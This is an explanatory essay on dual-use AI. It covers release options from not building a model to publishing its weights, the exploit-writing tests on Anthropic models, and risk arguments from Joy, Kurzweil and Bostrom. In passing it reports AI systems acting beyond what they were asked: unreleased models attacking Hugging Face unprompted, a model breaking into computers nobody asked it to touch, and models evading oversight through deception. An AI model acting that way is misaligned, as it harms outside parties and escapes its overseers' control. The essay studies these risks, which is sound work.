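# Dual-Use AI: Withholding Dangerous Capabilities or Securing Them Against Misuse

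## What dual-use AI is and what the choices are

A dual-use AI system can do valuable work and can also help someone cause serious harm. Computer security is one example, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Within twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error in the part of the browser that runs code from websites, a type of error that can let an attacker overwrite data. Over two weeks, it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and released most of the fixes in the next version of the browser.

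Someone who wanted to break into computers could have used the same list. To test how much the model could help such a person, Anthropic's researchers gave it the flaws and asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two that worked, and only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the "sandbox" that limits what a successful attack can reach. At that point, the model was much more useful to someone fixing the browser than to someone attacking it.

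The gap closed within weeks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla reports that its engineers used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in a single release.

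### Defining dual use

The term "dual-use" is older than AI. US federal regulations apply it to goods with both commercial and military uses (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*), while other writers apply it to anything that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The wider sense suits AI better, since a thief with no military connection could use AI to exploit a browser flaw. A dual-use capability here means an ability of an AI system that can be used for both beneficial work and serious, deliberate harm.

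The US government wrote a more exact definition into Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concerns the "dual-use foundation model". This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order gives three examples of what such a model might do:

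- substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met this definition even if its developer offered it with safeguards against the dangerous uses, because the definition was based on what the model could do, regardless of what the public could get out of it in practice. This distinction is useful because most of a developer's choices limit the availability of a capability without removing it from the model.

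The definition lists only harms, so it leaves out the fact that a model that finds flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues wanted later versions to account for defensive uses and specify how much ability amounts to a "serious risk".

It also no longer has legal force, because President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The wording remains shared vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues had based a proposal for reporting dangerous capabilities on it, and NIST, the US standards agency, used it to set the scope of its draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

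The category that has since entered US policy is narrower and harder to inspect. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduced the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark that tests cyber ability but not biological weapons. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that officials had finalised the accompanying framework in August without publishing it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know, in *The Many Open Questions*. The revoked definition remains more useful for public discussion because people can read it.

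### Misuse, accidents and misaligned behaviour

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. NIST's draft covers only misuse, not accidents. It also counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what would exist without it.

An AI system that works on browser code could cause harm in three ways. If a criminal asks it for an exploit and gets one, that is misuse. If an engineer asks it for a repair and the repair opens a new, unnoticed hole, that is an accident. If the system breaks into a computer that nobody asked it to touch, its behaviour is misaligned, meaning that it differs from what its developers and users wanted. The executive order's definition mixes these together. Helping with weapons or cyberattacks is mainly misuse, whereas evading human control is mainly misaligned behaviour, although a person could also ask a model to do it.

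The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Checking who the users are can keep a criminal away from a model, but it doesn't stop the model from going wrong for an honest user. NIST says misuse also depends on factors outside the model, including the attacker's motives and resources and society's defences. Many attacks require a series of tasks, and a model can help with only some of them. For example, someone with good instructions for making a pathogen may still lack the laboratory.

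### Seven options for a developer

A developer that expects a model to have a dual-use capability has at least seven options, ranging from most restrictive to most open.

1. Do not build the model. Nobody can steal, leak or misuse a model that does not exist. The cost is everything good the model would have done, which could be a great deal if the dangerous ability comes bundled with general competence, as it did in Mythos Preview. The developer can change its mind at any time, and its restraint does not bind competitors.

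2. Build the model without the capability, for instance by leaving certain virology papers out of the training material. The rest of the model stays useful, but the vaccine researcher loses the same help as the terrorist. The developer can restore the missing knowledge with further training. So, in principle, can anyone else who obtains the model's parameters.

3. Build the model and keep it internal. This shuts out every outside user, and the remaining dangers are theft and abuse by the developer's own staff. The company can still profit from using the model itself, while hospitals or browser makers that could have used it go without. It can release the model later if it chooses.

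4. Release the model to selected organisations. Most attackers get nothing and the chosen defenders can start work. A small firm that nobody thought to invite is left out, and each organisation on the list is one more place from which access could leak. The developer can cut off a partner, though it cannot recall an exploit that the partner has already produced.

5. Release the capability to verified users. Here anyone may apply, and people who establish their identity and purpose get in. Anonymous attackers do not, but a convincing liar might, as might a thief who takes over somebody's account. Honest users pay with delay and some loss of privacy, and an amateur with no employer to vouch for them may fail the check. Closing an account is easy once the developer has spotted the abuse.

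6. Release the model to everyone with safeguards, meaning technical or organisational measures that reduce misuse of a model in use. Training a model to refuse certain requests is one such measure. It will stop some attackers and annoy some legitimate users whose questions look suspicious. NIST describes safeguards as often brittle, since a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when the user rephrases it. The developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the service, which ends further misuse without undoing what has already happened.

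7. Publish the weights, another name for the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. This gives the widest benefit: outside researchers can examine the model directly, and small companies can build on it without permission. It stops no one, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot see what they do. It is also irreversible in practice, since nobody can recall the copies.

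Withholding means not creating a capability, or creating it but not making it available to outsiders. The first three options do this. Securing means making a capability available with measures meant to stop malicious use, and public release with safeguards is the clearest case. Withholding and securing are two ends of a range, and many of the difficult decisions fall in between. A release to selected organisations, for example, withholds the capability from almost everyone while securing it for a few. A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all its means of withholding or securing the capability.

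A developer can also take two positions at once. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and to a restricted group as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Company policies have been slower to address such arrangements. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly settle whether to deploy a model, and leave open how to release one that is cleared for deployment but still dangerous if misused.

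A company can widen access to an internal model later, but it cannot recall weights it has published. This is a reason to start with tight restrictions when the danger is uncertain. Other considerations often weigh against waiting, since defenders lose time and a competitor may release something similar in the meantime.

### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

In 2019, OpenAI made an early attempt to move along the range in deliberate steps with a language model called GPT-2. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts on social media. OpenAI had built it in four sizes, and the larger ones generally wrote better. Its researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, said that staggering the releases left time for risk analysis and let them apply what they learned from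 smaller models to larger ones. This case for staggered release became the main theme of the company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the medium version followed in May, the large one in August and the largest in November. OpenAI also shared the model with research partners during this period, including a centre for the study of terrorism and extremism. After the August release, it planned to publish the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, within a few months. OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change that plan.

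When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. They had also found that text from larger models was harder to identify as machine-written.

It is hard to say what this outcome proves, because the model may have been harmless from the start or misuse may have gone unseen. OpenAI itself acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The company also did not fully control the timing. CSET records that several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all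 the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice, arguing that the field would one day have to handle high-stakes research and would have to create precedents if it had none to learn from. That seems to me the better argument for it, since GPT-2 was too weak to be much of a test of whether staging prevents harm.

Later writers generalised the idea of intermediate release. Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps control after release by letting people use a model under controlled conditions instead of handing them the model itself. Irene Solaiman described release as a gradient, with many degrees between fully closed and fully open, according to how much control the developer gives up. Landolt and colleagues place both proposals in the same line of work as GPT-2's staging. The options of releasing a model to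 selected organisations, to verified users, or to the public with safeguards all depend on structured access, because a developer can cut off a user or block a request only while it controls the model.

The restricted releases of 2026 used the same tools, but with better evidence of danger. In 2019 OpenAI had feared what people might do with fluent text. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a group of companies and open-source developers in April 2026, it had already seen the model write working attacks, and Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had obtained them overnight. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release mainly to learn about the risks, whereas Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important systems before comparable models became widely available. Two months later the US government adopted a version of this approach in Executive Order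 14409. Developers may voluntarily give federal agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

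## The argument for not building or not releasing a dangerous system

The companies that restricted their releases in 2026 all assumed that somebody outside the company should have the model. An older argument is that nobody should build certain technologies. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known version of it in *Wired* magazine in 2000, when he called for "relinquishment" of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy expected that college laboratories would soon be able to make designer pathogens, and feared that machines able to copy themselves would follow. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which were hard to invent but, once invented, would have been easy for others to copy.

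The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nanotechnology grows out of a trend towards miniaturisation that runs through countless projects, so there is no single programme to stop. Banning the whole field would forfeit its medical benefits and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. For instance, nanotechnologists might agree never to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, but continue the rest of their work.

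A general AI model resembles a whole field more than it resembles one device, because its dangerous abilities come from much the same training as its useful ones. Anyone who wants to withhold it therefore has to argue about a particular capability in a particular system, and has to show roughly six things:

1. The system gives real uplift towards grave harm, meaning that people could do much more damage with it than with the other tools they have.
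2. Some of the people who got access would try.
3. Safeguards would fail often enough to matter.
4. Defences could not catch up in time.
5. Withholding would keep the capability from those people.
6. The benefits lost are smaller than the harm avoided.

These premises come out differently for software exploitation and for pathogen design, the two capabilities behind most of the worry about misuse.

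### Uplift, and the people who would use it

Researchers can measure uplift in software directly by running the exploit and seeing whether it works. Mythos Preview passed this test against Firefox. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that the company would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

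Nobody can run the equivalent test for a pandemic. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that some leading AI systems without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. Such a score shows that a model has a virologist's knowledge, but not that a beginner could grow, handle and spread a virus with its help. The first premise is therefore close to established for exploits, but plausible and unproved for pathogens.

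The second premise is easy to accept for software, because hacking is profitable. Hendrycks and colleagues point to North Korea, which has taken billions through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. Far fewer people want to start a pandemic, which might kill them too, but some do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological and nuclear weapons, and in 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

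In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In any large population a few people would do it, out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happened, and many cities would be destroyed. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom regards this as luck, and thinks the next invention may not be as difficult to use.

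Bostrom's more general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some stage produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

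A technology can create this kind of vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, even a few would-be attackers would matter greatly, because only one would have to succeed. Thousands of criminals with browser exploits could together do enormous damage, but it is hard to see any one of them ending civilisation.

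### How good safeguards would have to be

The same difference affects how much imperfect safeguards help. Damage from ordinary hacking grows roughly in proportion to the number of attackers, so a safeguard that stops half of them prevents about half the damage.

With a weapon of mass destruction, the risk falls much more slowly as the number of attackers falls. Bostrom notes that nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, or therefore how many users it would take to devastate civilisation. If that number could be anything from one to 100,000, with each of the five tenfold steps equally likely, then halving the number of attackers cuts it by only 0.3 of a step (the base-10 logarithm of two) and lowers the chance of disaster by about six percentage points. A safeguard that stopped 99 attackers in every 100 would cut the number by two steps and lower the chance by up to 40 points,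 which is well worth having but still leaves a lot of danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly optimistic about safeguards on models that a company runs itself. They describe systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their protections before one succeeded. A lone poisoner might well give up before trying that many times. But if one skilled person finds a method that works and publishes it, everyone else can use it until the developer blocks it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the third premise holds almost automatically.

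### Whether defences can keep up

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a test for when to let a dual-use technology spread. They would spread it widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and the harm could grow into a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but causes only local harm, they consider the decision debatable.

Pathogens fail this test. Treatments are slow to develop, the virus multiplies in the meantime, and many viruses still have no cure. Software varies. A browser that updates itself every few weeks can cope with a large number of newly found flaws, as Firefox did. The computers that run power grids and water systems may go unpatched for years because operators cannot interrupt the service, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that makes digital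 thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that eventually burn out transformers that take years to replace.

Kurzweil's best evidence against the fourth premise was the computer virus. People had predicted that self-copying programs would wreck the networks they spread through. Defences developed alongside them, and he estimated the damage at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He added that society had been fairly relaxed about computer viruses, which seldom killed anyone, and would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat.

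This reply works well for software, where a determined company can write and ship a repair in days. It works less well for biology, where urgency helps but researchers still have to test a vaccine and factories still have to make billions of doses. Society can depend less on speed by building up its resilience, but most of that work has to come before the outbreak.

### "Someone else will build it"

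The most common objection to the fifth premise is that restraint only hands the capability to somebody worse. Companies make this objection themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Some cases seem to support the objection. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused the Pentagon on safety grounds, and the Pentagon cut its use of the company's models and labelled it a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

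The Pentagon could switch so quickly because another company already had a suitable product. Where no rival has one yet, the first developer's restraint does delay the capability. Bostrom argues that this delay has some value even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, because the order of arrival matters. It is better for a protection to exist before the weapon it protects against, or soon after. He calls the policy of slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones differential technological development.

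Withholding research may have slowed Germany's nuclear program during the Second World War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists who feared a German bomb began holding back their results in 1940. One withheld paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Secrecy worked because publication would have corrected the Germans' mistake. A developer can't count on a rival making such a mistake, but the case shows that a competitor's eventual success is less certain than the objection supposes.

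People also misjudge their rivals. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible and vowed to tell no one. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Many of his colleagues had also justified their work by that threat, but they stayed on after Germany's defeat.

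Kurzweil's worry about driving work underground applies less to frontier AI than it did to nanotechnology. Training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large datacentres, which Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily spot. Secret work becomes easier as the cost of reproducing a given capability falls.

A developer that holds back also faces a problem from Bostrom's nuclear story. The physicist who has found an easy way to build a nuclear bomb must persuade colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the secret. An AI company that announces what its unreleased model can do likewise tells competitors that the goal is within reach. Bostrom concludes that secrecy is at best a stopgap. The general remedy he considers is preventive policing, in the extreme case with a camera and microphone around every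 neck. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. If leaving a few models unreleased works, it seems a smaller sacrifice than living under such a system.

### What the world would give up

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research on their treatments had stopped because terrorists might misuse it. This seems to me a decisive argument against giving up all of biotechnology. Bostrom largely agrees about sweeping bans, because he thinks halting all technological development would be an existential catastrophe. But he sees little loss in skipping particular inventions. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bombs much easier to produce.

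Detailed help with making a virus more dangerous is closer to laser enrichment than to cancer research, because most people will never need it. A developer could give access to the few virologists who do, after checking who they are. Exploit-writing is more widely useful, because every organisation that runs software benefits when someone finds its flaws before attackers do. If a developer never released a system that can write exploits, those flaws would remain for attackers to find by other means.

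The argument is strongest against publishing the weights of a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. For a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities, it justifies only a delay while defenders fix them. Both conclusions could change with new evidence on how much these models help attackers. A developer would also have to consider marginal risk, since a second model with the same abilities adds less danger than the first.

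### When developers disagree

These judgements are hard, and several developers may have to make them separately about much the same capability. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this alone makes harmful releases too likely, even if all the developers are well-meaning and unbiased.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would do one unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the value of publishing, and its estimate contains a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. Each publishes only if its own estimate comes out positive. A single developer will get this wrong about 16% of the time. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which gives:

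| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

When several developers could each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one decides for everyone. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will be optimistic enough to release it. Similarly, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, who released some in 1859 thinking that a few would do little harm.

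One remedy is for developers to share evidence and try to agree, and another is for each to set a higher bar for acting. A developer can ask what it would believe if it knew that it was the only one in favour, since its decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally likely, two agents do best by acting only when their estimate of a project's value exceeds 0.54, and four agents only when it exceeds 1.

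The curse also works in reverse. When any member of a group can block a good project, as with a veto in the UN Security Council, the most pessimistic member decides. Always deferring to the cautious would therefore block some good projects. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay, argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm, and complains that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

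AI companies don't fit the model exactly. They read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors overlap and the true figures should be lower than those in the table. They also profit from releasing systems, which should raise the figures. The curse applies most strongly to published weights because nobody can take them back.

### Withholding from some people and not others

Voluntary restraint isn't enough if the most optimistic developer can undo everyone else's caution. Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary halt to development because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without a way to verify compliance, each side would expect the other to cheat. They also reject unrestricted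 release, arguing that AI often favours the attacker.

Their alternative borrows from the control of nuclear material. Rival powers would keep building AI, but would cooperate to keep its most dangerous forms from terrorists and small rogue states, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with weapons of mass destruction. The strategy has three parts:

- Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, with export licences, inspections and chips that report their location.
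- Companies would protect model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal staff.
- Developers would put safeguards on the models they offer, and let researchers such as virologists have more after checking their identity.

The strictest proposal is an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues would rather have a rival superpower steal such a model than see it published, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use it for a biological weapon.

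This version of the argument requires a less optimistic view of human nature than Joy's, because states only have to want to restrict the capability as they already want to restrict plutonium. But it still assumes that states can be trusted with the capability, at least to the extent that fear of one another will restrain them. Chip controls also become somewhat less effective as training gets cheaper.

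In the United States, such a rule would also have to withstand a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher think constitutional protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Courts would probably uphold a licensing system for releases if Congress passed a law to create it. Classifying AI research would be much harder, because courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government could therefore restrict the release of a finished model more easily than the publication of the ideas needed to build one.

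### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried to stop the development of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, and living things mostly use just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people and many other organisms might fail to recognise it, and it could multiply.

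In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms and called on colleagues not to create them. The international scientific community has since taken up the question, according to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in CNRS Le journal. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. By June 2026, some of the scientists who expect the technology to become possible were pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research (Cara, 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*).

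Agreement that mirror life should not be created has not settled how to prevent it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that prevention is proving harder than one might think. Mirror-image molecules are useful in themselves and may lead to better medicines, so scientists have to decide where to stop on the path from molecule to organism. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated in November that a mirror organism was ten to thirty years away.

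Nobody can yet say whether the call has worked, because no one could have built the organism in the past two years anyway. The episode does show that scientists can broadly agree to forgo something while it is still distant and nobody earns money from it. As in Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, they are also giving up fairly little, since most of the medical promise lies in the molecules rather than the organism.

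AI developers rarely have such an obvious place to stop. To avoid an unplanned ability like Mythos Preview's exploit-writing, a company might have to give up the general improvement that produced it.

### Tools made mainly for harm

An app that turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude without her consent is much easier to judge than a dual-use system. It has almost no legitimate use, so society would lose almost nothing if it were withheld. Its ordinary customers do the harm, so the argument for withholding it doesn't depend on a possible catastrophe or a rare attacker. A general image model that can produce the same picture is dual-use, and its developer has to consider safeguards before abandoning it.

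The law reflects this distinction only in part. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not restrict the software used to make the images, but Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children.

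A ban on tools works best when their purpose is clear from their design or advertising. It would do little about a general model that someone has quietly adapted for the same purpose.

### Why keeping a model internal is weaker than not building it

A company that has already trained a dangerous general model can still decide not to release it. Whether to do so became an open dispute in November 2026. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some people thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

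Most of the fears Mills describes are about controlling the models rather than misuse by customers, but whether a company keeps a model internal or doesn't build it at all matters for misuse too. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

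The clearest difference is the risk of theft. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They consider it unrealistic to defend against the most capable states, which could take years and would cause American companies to lose many of their foreign researchers. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without its owner's controls.

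Employees are a danger as well. Some may leak a model because they believe that everyone should have it, or that AI systems should be free. Officials in another country may press a visiting researcher for secrets before letting them leave. An employee with access could also misuse the model without taking it out of the building. Even if all staff are loyal, an internal model can affect outsiders. Unreleased systems carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, though no one had asked them to.

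Withholding a system also gives power to the company that built it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff used "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. It had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions, and the improvement was smaller than the earlier jump to Mythos, but the case still shows that a developer can withhold a model from everyone else while getting full use of it.

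With a much stronger model, that arrangement would give one company an advantage in hacking or research that outsiders could neither share nor inspect. Mills reports that some people think the solution is for the top companies to keep frontier models in-house and sell outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business. This would keep the weights away from most attackers, but it would also let a few executives decide who benefits. Employees told Mills they feared those executives would put profit ahead of safety.

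## How the risks and benefits are weighed

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate its marginal risk, given that the world already contains other models, search engines and textbooks. As a formula:

*marginal risk = (probability of the harm with the release − probability without it) × damage if the harm occurs*

If a model explains how to grow a virus no better than a book found in any university library, its marginal risk is close to zero. If it also answers the follow-up questions that used to require a virologist, the risk could be large. The probabilities in the formula are very hard to estimate, so most of the work goes into estimating them.

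### From a threat to an estimate

NIST recommends that developers start by listing threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile identifies the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks where the model could help, and the harm that could result. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use a tool that finds software flaws differently. In biology, a person working alone who has taken one college course and wants to copy a known virus poses a different problem from a funded team that wants to design a new one.

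The developer then measures what the model can do. NIST suggests beginning with quick automated tests. If the model does badly on them, it probably lacks the dangerous ability, and the developer can stop testing. Otherwise, the developer moves on to slower, more realistic tests. The testers should push the model as hard as an attacker would, by rewording requests, connecting it to software tools or training it further. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the developer should allow for the difference.

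In biology, tests that are easy to run no longer do much to rule out dangerous capabilities. Reflection, which publishes open-weight models, compared its Beam model with 12 others in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% was enough to beat the median expert biologist.

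Such scores don't measure what a person could do with the model, so the developer also has to estimate uplift. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study productivity use "uplift" more broadly, for any improvement AI brings to human performance.

A developer can find out how much safeguards reduce the uplift by hiring a red team, a group that tries to get past them. NIST wants the team to know at least as much about the model as an attacker could, and to have no incentive to fail. A real attacker may have months, so the developer can make up for a short test by giving the team extra access or splitting the task into easier parts. The developer then compares the remaining uplift with what attackers can get elsewhere and weighs it against the benefits of release before deciding.

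### A worked example

These last steps are easier to follow with numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose the chance of a large biological attack in any given year is 0.010%, and releasing a new model without safeguards would raise it to 0.012%. An attack would kill one million people. The marginal risk is then:

(0.012% − 0.010%) × 1,000,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

Safeguards would remove 90% of the increase, leaving 2 expected deaths a year. In six months, another company will publish an equivalent open-weight model. From then on, attackers will have the ability whatever the first developer does.

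Withholding the model for those six months prevents about 10 expected deaths compared with releasing it unprotected, and about 1 compared with releasing it with safeguards. The 10 expected deaths represent a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths. Almost certainly, nobody would die if the model were released, with or without safeguards.

If the protected model would save more than one life in six months, perhaps by helping doctors diagnose rare diseases, releasing it does more good than withholding it. Removing the safeguards would make sense only if that saved at least nine further lives. Those lives would have to be saved by legitimate work that the safeguards block, and the developer could allow much of that work by exempting verified biologists.

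The answer depends heavily on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Each row below changes one input and keeps the rest of the example the same.

| Change to the example | Expected deaths avoided by withholding, compared with unprotected release | Compared with protected release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Attack probability starts at 0.110% and rises to 0.112% | 10 | 1 |
| Attack probability rises to 0.020% instead of 0.012% | 50 | 5 |
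| An attack kills 100 million people | 1,000 | 100 |
| Safeguards remove 50% of the increase | 10 | 5 |
| Safeguards remove 99% of the increase | 10 | 0.1 |
| The open model arrives in two years | 40 | 4 |

The starting probability doesn't matter by itself, because only the increase counts. Estimates of the increase and of the number of deaths could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and either error could reverse the comparison with the benefits. The better the safeguards, the less withholding the model adds to them. A developer has little reason to withhold this model if it trusts its safeguards to remove 99% of the increase, but much more reason if it trusts them to remove only half.

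The example assumes that the open model arrives in six months whether or not the developer releases its own, but a release may speed rivals up if they can learn from the released model's answers. Suppose that withholding would have delayed the open model to nine months. A protected release then leads to 1 expected death in the first six months and 5 in the next three, when attackers have an unprotected model that they otherwise wouldn't have yet. Even though the safeguards worked as promised, the total is 6 instead of 1.

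### Laboratory trials

Nobody can measure a rise in the yearly chance of a biological attack from 0.010% to 0.012%, but researchers can measure how much a model helps untrained people do laboratory biology, which contributes to that chance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

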